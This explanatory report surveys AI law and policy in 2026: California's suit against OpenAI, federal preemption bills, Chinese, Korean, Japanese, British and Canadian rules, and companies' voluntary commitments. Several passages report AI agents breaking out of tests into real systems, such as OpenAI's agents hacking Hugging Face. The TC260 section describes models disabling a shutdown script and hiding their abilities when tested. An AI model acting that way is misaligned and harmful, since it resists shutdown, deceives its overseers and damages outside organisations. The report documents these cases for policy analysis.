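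The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights a whole community shares. California's nuisance statute dates from 1872. Bonta argues that almost anything relying on a computer or the internet could be at risk if OpenAI loses control of its agents again. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.

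Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri pointed to stronger safeguards and to technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. He also said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disagrees, and accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

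The argument that other laboratories have the same problem is a weak defence to the first claim. If OpenAI assured people that its tests were secure when it knew they weren't, the assurance would be false even if its competitors' tests had the same problem. The argument is stronger against the second claim, because a court that declares this kind of testing a nuisance could expose every frontier developer to similar suits. OpenAI can also argue that the attack harmed one company rather than the public, and that the company could sue on its own behalf.

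One likely reason for using the older laws instead of California's SB 53 is that SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and nobody has shown that it caused anything like $1 billion in damage. The older laws have no such thresholds. SB 53's definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to undermine monitoring, but not during a test designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's agents were in a cybersecurity test, so lawyers could argue for years over whether the attack qualified.

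Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants it to return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from the alleged violations, and he is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents once for each of the two defendants, the penalty would be at most $400,000. But it could count misleading statements to the public instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants.

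The court order would matter more than the money because a judge could require particular safeguards or outside monitoring whenever OpenAI tests dangerous models, which SB 53 does not require. But the order would bind only OpenAI and could take years to obtain. The court had not ruled on any of these claims by early December.

Like California, other states are using existing law against OpenAI. Boone reports that at least eight had already sued the company over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to children and other users. Florida's Republican attorney general announced what his office calls the first state-led suit in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Those suits are about a product on sale, while California's is about what happens inside a laboratory before a release. State officials in both parties evidently want to keep their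 power over AI companies, which helps explain why preemption has been hard to pass.

### The federal bills of 2026

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Broadband Breakfast reported that month that 11 had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

The most ambitious proposal was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft released on 4 June by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Like SB 53, it would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risk. In return, it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. State laws on how people use or deploy AI would remain in force.

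Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. On 23 July, Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a narrower bill on advanced models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's requirements increase with the size of the developer. The requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

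Anthropic also shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft leaked in the autumn. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls it a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he concludes that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have displaced. Anthropic had previously helped pass SB 53, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company argued for a stronger version than the one that became law. He has accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better.

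The federal proposals are stronger on audits than the state laws. The June draft would require two audits a year for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, while Illinois will require one and California and New York require none. The GW Regulatory Studies Center contrasts this with the EU, which relies on a manufacturer's own declaration that its product complies. A federal audit would answer European campaigners' complaint that regulators have to rely too much on what companies tell them.

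The June draft would also raise penalties, allowing fines of up to $1 million a day. A company that failed to publish a proper framework for 90 days could owe $90 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated the failure as one violation. But fines come after a violation, and whether the government could stop a dangerous model is a separate issue. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic's draft for what seemed an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a system. The draft also contained language apparently meant to stop states from blocking dangerous deployments.

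The proposals lose most of their support over preemption. Trahan's office says the June draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new national standards. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that what is now a minimum for state AI laws would become "a federal ceiling", which would prevent states from adding stricter rules.

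A federal law with audits twice a year and a 72-hour reporting deadline would be stricter than SB 53 on the day it passed. If the law let states set stricter rules, California could respond to the next incident like the Hugging Face attack by requiring reports within 24 hours or safer test environments. If it prevented them from doing so, California would have to wait for Congress to update the law, and Congress has not yet passed even one such law. The three-year limit makes this less serious, but three years is a long time in AI development.

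Companies also have a fair complaint that a federal floor, which would let states set stronger rules, could eventually leave them with fifty versions of the same duty. The burden has been small so far because the first three states copied so much from one another, but it would grow if later states wrote conflicting definitions or required different tests. Plans for federal legislation that appeared in November would still keep stronger state laws, so the debate may be moving towards a floor.

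### After the midterms

Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections and will control both chambers of Congress from January. Bills not enacted by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will expire and have to be reintroduced. Obernolte's party will be in the minority, but Trahan and other Democrats who support a federal standard will be in a stronger position.

A tougher law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. If every member votes, an override takes 290 of 435 votes in the House and 67 of 100 in the Senate, so Democrats would need many Republicans to join them. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the new Congress as a chance for light regulation that addresses core concerns without holding back innovation. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, which favours limited government,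 and many Democrats will want stricter rules.

*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, Klaassen and Klonick, 2026) argues that the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. The obvious bargain would give Democrats audits and fines and the White House preemption of state laws, but Democrats have less reason to accept it than they did in June. If Congress does nothing, the New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January as planned, and the next attempt at preemption will have to get through a Congress that Democrats control.

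## What AI laws have China and other countries passed?

China began regulating AI services before the EU finished its AI Act, and it goes further than Europe or the United States by requiring companies to satisfy a regulator before they open a chatbot to the public. The regulator mostly checks what the chatbot says, and much less whether the model could help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control. South Korea has passed a law with duties that address dangers like these, though it is generally not yet fining companies that break them. Japan's AI law has no penalties. Canada's bill lapsed, and Britain had not published its promised bill by the end of 2025.

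### How many AI laws does China have?

Whether China has many AI laws or none depends on what counts as an AI law. The law firm guide CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* states that no dedicated AI law is in force, and Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported in November that China still had no unified national AI law. However, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites legal scholars who describe China as the first country to implement binding AI rules.

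Both descriptions are correct. Chinese ministries regulate one technology at a time, through measures based on older cybersecurity and data laws. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach. A count of statutes leaves out these measures, although they bind companies, while a count of official documents includes ethics codes and technical guides that nobody has to follow. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026), for instance, describes a national safety framework as a mandate when it is only guidance.

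China may pass a single AI law. Three groups of Chinese legal scholars have published drafts, most recently a 13-page one from Nanjing University in April 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The same month, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a single law and that it would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. By November the government seemed to have sided with the scholars, promising to speed up work on comprehensive legislation.

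### China's binding rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's internet regulator, first regulated recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a feed. Since March 2022, companies have had to let users turn off personalized recommendations, and they may not use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices. Under synthetic media rules that took effect in January 2023, a company whose tool edits faces or voices must tell users to get consent from the person whose face or voice is being edited, and must label output that could mislead the public.

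China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, compete fairly, respect individual rights and be reasonably transparent and reliable. The first duty makes the measures a tool of censorship as well as consumer protection, because the procedure that can catch a chatbot insulting an ethnic minority also stops it from discussing the Tiananmen massacre of 1989.

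Since September 2025, services that generate text, images, audio or video have generally had to add a label that people can see or hear, plus a hidden one in the file's data. Social media platforms must look for the hidden label and tell users when they find it.

The Cybersecurity Law ranks above all these measures because the national legislature passed it, but its AI provision, Article 20, is the weakest of the set and places no new duty on companies. Under Article 20, the state supports AI research and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and security oversight. Legislators added the article after committee members, local governments and members of the public asked for the law to address AI, according to Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*. The amendment, which took effect on 1 January 2026, also raised fines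 for breaches of cybersecurity obligations and extended the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Those changes probably matter more to an AI company than Article 20.

The newest rules cover AI companions, meaning services that offer continuous emotional interaction. Since 15 July 2026, companies have not been allowed to offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors. Regulators softened parts of their draft, which would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user seemed suicidal. In the final text, they replaced that requirement with "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact.

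### Getting a chatbot approved

Suppose a company wants to offer a new chatbot to the public in China. The procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. The company works out whether the measures apply. They exempt research and in-house tools that the public in mainland China can't use. The full procedure is for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots.
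2. It checks its training data, removes illegal material and writes instructions for the people who label the data.
3. It tests the model against a national standard issued in April 2025, which lists 31 risks under content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. The standard is formally only a recommendation, but it spells out what the assessment should look for.
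4. It files the results with the provincial office of the CAC, along with its test questions, its data-labelling rules and a list of blocked keywords. Officials can try the model themselves.
5. The provincial office forwards the file to the CAC in Beijing, which can ask for changes. Once the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list. The company must also register its algorithm. A company that only builds an app on somebody else's approved model usually has a simpler local registration.
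6. After release, the company labels output and handles complaints. If it finds the model producing illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model and tell the authorities.

This procedure is formally an assessment and a filing, but it works much like a licence because a company can't lawfully launch without completing it. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024, so the procedure has not stopped Chinese companies from releasing many models.

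Chinese regulators enforce these rules. They can take down services that haven't filed, and they expect app stores to check that a service has filed before listing it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). The founder of the companion service Alien Chat faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content its AI generated. The CAC's Shanghai office ran special enforcement campaigns on generative AI in late 2025 (Bird & Bird's *China TMT*), and Mills reports that the CAC sanctioned two apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for labelling violations. By comparison, the European Commission had only put questions to model developers by early December 2026.

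### What China does about severe risks

A model could pass all these tests and still be dangerous. Zhang and colleagues find that China's measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and contain little on preventing catastrophes. The current standard builds on a 2024 technical document that called for at least 1,000 test questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of them. A chatbot could therefore give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable if the answers are rude or biased, but one accurate answer about making a pathogen spread more easily could cause a disaster.

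The other gap is the exemption for research and in-house tools. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release, and a Chinese company running a similar test would not have needed the CAC's approval. Newer measures, issued by ten Chinese institutions in April 2026, do cover this stage. They require companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees to review AI projects before they go ahead, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The measures' effect will depend on standards still to be written, and on whether company committees are willing to stop their employers' most valuable projects.

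Chinese officials have written at length about severe AI risks in non-binding documents. The most important is a safety framework from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its first edition, in September 2024, included a scenario in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and seeks power. The second edition, a year later, added "preventing loss of control" as a principle, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In that edition, TC260 also acknowledged that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment welcomed the admission but was unsatisfied with the proposed countermeasure, which was to better assess how flaws spread from open-source models.

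TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, is more specific. It describes models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores. It also reports signs that AI is improving itself at an accelerating rate, and says people should watch whether this will outpace people's ability to control it. It calls for further study of common standards for catastrophic risk. But it also calls innovation and development the first priority, and lists foreign export controls on chips and software among the safety risks. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a long Chinese document about AI *anquan* may have only a few pages on the dangers that worry Bengio or the British institute.

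Other official documents cover what to do when something goes wrong. A national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. Guidelines on AI agents, issued by the CAC and other agencies in May 2026, ask developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour.

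Chinese regulators can move fast when a risk looks immediate. When the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through companies and local governments in early 2026, they restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Their reason was data security, although another government body had warned that the agent might delete a user's emails by mistake.

The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western company's safety framework comes from outside government. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a frontier risk management framework in July 2025. It has "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, with thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A developer whose model nears a yellow line should add safeguards before continuing, and crossing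 a red line can lead to limits on development or release. The framework is voluntary and is meant as an example for developers to copy. A Concordia survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require both evaluations for catastrophic risk and a framework of this kind. China is better placed than most countries to do this because it already has an office that reviews models before release and could add new tests. Soft guidance has also become firmer there before, when a technical guide grew into the standard used in today's assessments.

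It is less clear whether China's leaders want to. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. But AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over highly advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. That judgement may prove wrong. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the British AI Security Institute's test environment.

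### South Korea's law without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Yoo (2026) counts it as the world's second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's. This ranking leaves out China because its AI rules are spread across separate measures. Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the Act into three tracks: transparency, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader duties for "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, hiring and lending.

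The frontier rules start at 10^26 operations, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. That matches California's threshold and is ten times the EU's. Under Article 32, a developer above this threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and report these measures to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act also covers foreign companies, and the larger ones must appoint a representative in South Korea. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system can fall under both the frontier and high-impact rules. The Act provides for an AI Safety Research Institute to evaluate risks.

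South Korea's maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) lists grounds for a fine that include failing to appoint a representative, refusing an inspection and disobeying a corrective order. A developer that neglects its Article 32 duties would therefore normally be fined only if it disobeyed a ministry order to improve. The power to give orders matters more than the fine, because the ministry can suspend a service it considers a threat to safety.

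For now, the ministry is hardly using these powers. It announced a grace period of at least a year for fines. AlgeriaTech reports that investigations continue, but Yoo and the US International Trade Administration say the ministry is deferring investigations too, except in serious cases such as deaths or human rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar no bite* quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

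There is a reasonable case for a first year without fines, since companies are learning a new law and the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the standards weren't ready. The criteria for high-impact AI were still in dispute six months after the Act took effect, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). Amendments that came into force that July dealt with other things, including preference for AI products in public purchasing. On 8 December the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, used the same argument to ask the government to extend the deferral beyond January 2027, saying companies could not prepare for rules whose details weren't settled (Kim (2026), in *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*). If the government agrees, compliance with the safety duties will continue to depend mostly on companies' goodwill.

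### Japan's promotion act

Japan has relied on voluntary cooperation from the start. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September that year. Most of the Act covers what the government will do. It created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national AI plan, which the cabinet approved in December 2025. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy. When an AI system violates people's rights, officials can investigate and offer guidance or advice, but the Act doesn't let them fine a company that ignores it.

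Japan's AI Act carries no penalties, but it counts the same on lists of national AI laws as the EU's, which allows fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's turnover. Japanese companies tend to take official guidance seriously, so the Act may influence them more than its text suggests. Foreign frontier developers have less reason to follow such guidance. Japan's copyright, privacy and criminal laws also apply to AI and carry penalties, but they were not written to address models that evade human control.

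### The British and Canadian bills

Britain hosted the first AI summit and runs one of the most capable government testing bodies, but it had no frontier AI law at the end of 2025. Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised one for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the law would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the AI Safety Institute more independence. In 2025 ministers delayed the bill in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright. They had published neither bill by the end of the year, so the institute's testing remained voluntary.

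Canada got further, with its government introducing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, C-27. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of high-impact systems, and ministers later proposed adding duties for general-purpose ones. The worst offences could have cost a company C$25 million or 5 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Critics complained that the bill left too much for later regulations to define. The bill was still in committee when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025, which ended the session and all unfinished government bills.

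Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said soon afterwards that the country would stop "over-indexing" on warnings and regulation. Canada was left with a voluntary code from 2023. By late 2026, Solomon had become one of the more urgent advocates of a Technology Stability Board and was asking other governments to help build international oversight.

### The laws compared

| Law or bill | In force | Whom it binds | Duties on severe risks | Enforcement so far |
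| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, recommendation algorithm rules | March 2022 | Online services that rank or recommend content | None specific to frontier models | Part of the CAC's regular supervision |
| China, synthetic media rules | January 2023 | Services that generate or edit media, and their users | None specific to frontier models | Part of the CAC's regular supervision |
| China, generative AI measures | August 2023 | Services open to the public in mainland China | No required tests for catastrophic risk | Review before release; takedowns of unfiled services |
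| China, labelling measures | September 2025 | AI services, platforms and app stores | None | Reported sanctions against two apps |
| China, Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | January 2026 | The state; no new company duties | General aim of monitoring and assessing risk | Nothing for companies to breach |
| China, AI companion rules | July 2026 | Services offering continuous emotional interaction | None; they mainly protect users, especially children | Too recent to judge |
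| South Korea, AI Basic Act | January 2026 | AI companies serving South Korea, including foreign ones | Risk assessment, risk reduction and incident monitoring from 10^26 operations | Fines and most investigations deferred until at least January 2027 |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | September 2025, in full | Mainly the government; companies should cooperate | None specific | Guidance and advice only; no penalties |
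| Britain, frontier AI bill | Not published by the end of 2025 | Would cover developers of the most powerful models | Binding agreements on testing were planned | None |
| Canada, Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Never; lapsed in January 2025 | Would have covered companies with high-impact systems | Risk assessment and reduction for high-impact systems | None |

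## Have AI companies kept the promises they made to governments?

Leading AI companies made safety promises to governments at the White House in 2023, at the Seoul summit in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. The G7 also drew up a code of conduct for them. The largest American developers kept most of the promises that outsiders could check, though some kept them only in part. Many of the other promises were too vague to test or concerned things that only a company's staff can see.

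### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments were supposed to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but that did not cancel the commitments.

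Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on how well they could show that they had kept the commitments by the end of 2024. The table gives each company's average score.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teaming | To have staff and outsiders attack their models, looking for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | 35% |
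| Information sharing | To exchange information about risks with governments and one another | 53% |
| Model-weight security | To limit who can reach unreleased weights and watch for insiders who might steal them | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | To reward people who find and report flaws | 34% |
| Content marking | To develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
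| Public reporting | To publish what models can and cannot do, and how the company tested their safety | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | To study risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and to protect children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | To support AI work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about AI | 35% |

The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so a company that stayed behind the leaders had promised very little. In September the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best one.

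### How the companies scored

The White House had not defined what would count as keeping a commitment, so Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the original text. The three indicators for model-weight security, for example, are whether a company keeps its weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and restricts access to staff who need it.

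With 16 companies, that made 480 answers. For each one, the researchers searched documents the company had published by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them scored every answer separately and agreed on 363, or 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the promises, and it is hard to blame a company for misreading a promise that is this unclear.

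OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent). Anthropic scored 80 per cent, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple came last with 13 per cent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before it. The mean was 53 per cent.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the September group 45 per cent.

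This doesn't show that the pledge changed what the early signatories did. Wang and colleagues suspect that those companies' practices were already closer to the commitments, which seems right. OpenAI had outside experts attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do such testing.

The companies scored worst on model-weight security, which matters because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without its developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and none got full marks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, because Palantir gets zero in the text and 100 per cent in the charts. This inconsistency hardly affects the overall mean.

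### Why a zero does not prove a broken promise

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company with an excellent programme for catching insider threats could score zero if it had never described the programme publicly. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish information.

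Even so, secrecy can't explain all the low scores. Eight companies scored zero for third-party reporting, which mainly involves offering rewards for finding flaws. A company that wants people to claim a reward has good reason to advertise it. And at least one company showed publicly that it met each indicator on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed something without helping thieves.

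Some of the zero scores reflect a promise that didn't suit the company. The White House asked much the same of all 16 companies, including several that mostly build products on other companies' models and have few valuable weights to protect. Meta had regularly released its main models' weights to the public, so the promise mattered for those models only until their release.

High scores can mislead too. Half of the 16 companies got a full score for marking AI-generated audio and images because they made no models that produce any. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, which is still the best result for any commitment. Every company got a point for belonging to a forum on AI safety just by joining a consortium that the US government ran. All 16 also published their models' capabilities, which companies have a commercial reason to do anyway.

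The researchers gave a company credit for a relevant step even if something else the company did worked against that step. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms makes child sexual exploitation harder to detect. The researchers interpreted other indicators more strictly than the companies did. Meta counted publishing material about its models as sharing information, but Wang and colleagues required it to share more than it had made public. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, because of agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

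These scores describe the companies at the end of 2024. The companies have since replaced their main models, and EU and Californian law now covers some of the subjects of their promises, including the protection of model weights. A new study would probably find more evidence on those subjects, but it would be hard to tell whether a company had acted because of its promise or because of the law.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

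The companies' next set of promises, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was more demanding. The UK government published them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the summit. Sixteen companies agreed to them at first, and four more had joined by February 2025. The group was more international than the one at the White House and included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China.

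Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so.

This is the strongest promise that AI companies have jointly made to governments, because it can require a company to stop if it reaches certain thresholds. The White House commitments of 2023 didn't require any company to hold back a model, whatever its tests found. But each company sets its own thresholds. One that sets them very high may never have to stop, and one that describes them vaguely can argue that it hasn't reached them.

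METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and tracks published safety policies, counted twelve companies with such a policy in March 2025, a month after the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, though xAI had published only a draft policy by the deadline.

Eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework in November 2025, nine months after the deadline. They were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. These eight clearly broke the promise, which required a public document by a set date. The 12 that published included all the leading American developers, whose models were the main reason for the commitments.

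Counting published documents overstates how well the companies kept their promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories on every part of it and announced the results nine days after the deadline. Ten had failed at least one part, including Meta and xAI, which had published something, and Mistral, which had not. Six companies got an F, probably the six that were missing from METR's list. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-minus. The group also found that the risk thresholds were vague and incomplete across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

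The Midas Project campaigns for stricter oversight, so a harsh grade from it is unsurprising, but its main complaint is easy to check against the text. A document without clear thresholds doesn't fulfill the central part of the Seoul promise, even if it is published on time.

No government had taken responsibility for following up. The day after the voluntary commitments fell due, the Paris summit's declaration noted them but didn't list which companies had met them. Some later rules require part of what the companies promised. Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, so it has to give the AI Office a safety framework, though it doesn't necessarily have to publish all of it. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks, but most of the eight missing companies probably fall below its thresholds for computation or revenue.

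### The G7's code of conduct

In October 2023, the G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, usually called the Hiroshima code after the city where the group's leaders had met that May. Its 11 points cover subjects such as risk management, data protection, technical standards and public reporting. The sixth covers security, including the protection of model weights. Wang and colleagues point out that companies did not sign the code the way they signed the White House and Seoul commitments. This makes it harder to accuse any company of breaking it.

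In February 2025, the OECD opened a voluntary questionnaire to collect evidence on how organisations apply the code's 11 points. Organisations describe what they do, and the OECD publishes their answers. Thirteen companies promised at the launch to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms such as Fujitsu and NTT. Meta and xAI were not among them.

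The OECD analysed the first 20 reports later that year. Organisations commonly described testing their systems by trying to make them misbehave, while tools for marking AI-generated content were less widespread outside the largest technology companies. The reports make companies easier to compare because everyone answers the same questions. But companies write their own reports and participation is voluntary, so the reports give little information about whether the code has changed anyone's behaviour.

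### The 2026 Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then owned by SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. All six companies had already made the Seoul commitments. The Accord followed a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

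According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, wrote the first draft. He got the idea from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at the state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg circulated the draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped to gather support. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, but neither company signed, although both had made the 2023 and 2024 commitments.

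The text itself takes up one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
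2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The Accord had no deadlines when they signed it, and it has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. But the Accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

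The signatories and their allies disagreed from the first day about what the Accord had achieved. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets this as a claim that the job was done. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objected that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing".

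Rugaber and colleagues also note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. OpenAI, for instance, has had a safety committee on its board since 2024. The third layer goes further than what companies promised in Seoul, which was only to explain how, if at all, outsiders took part in assessing risks. Six of them have now agreed to let an outsider examine their controls, which Illinois law will not require until 2028.

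However, the Accord has no thresholds and no promise to stop. The company also chooses its auditor, who reports to the company's board. Trump did not seem keen on outside inspection when he spoke to reporters. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes him as saying it was "very hard" for anyone to come and get into such complex models. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with any misuse.

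### What has happened since the signing

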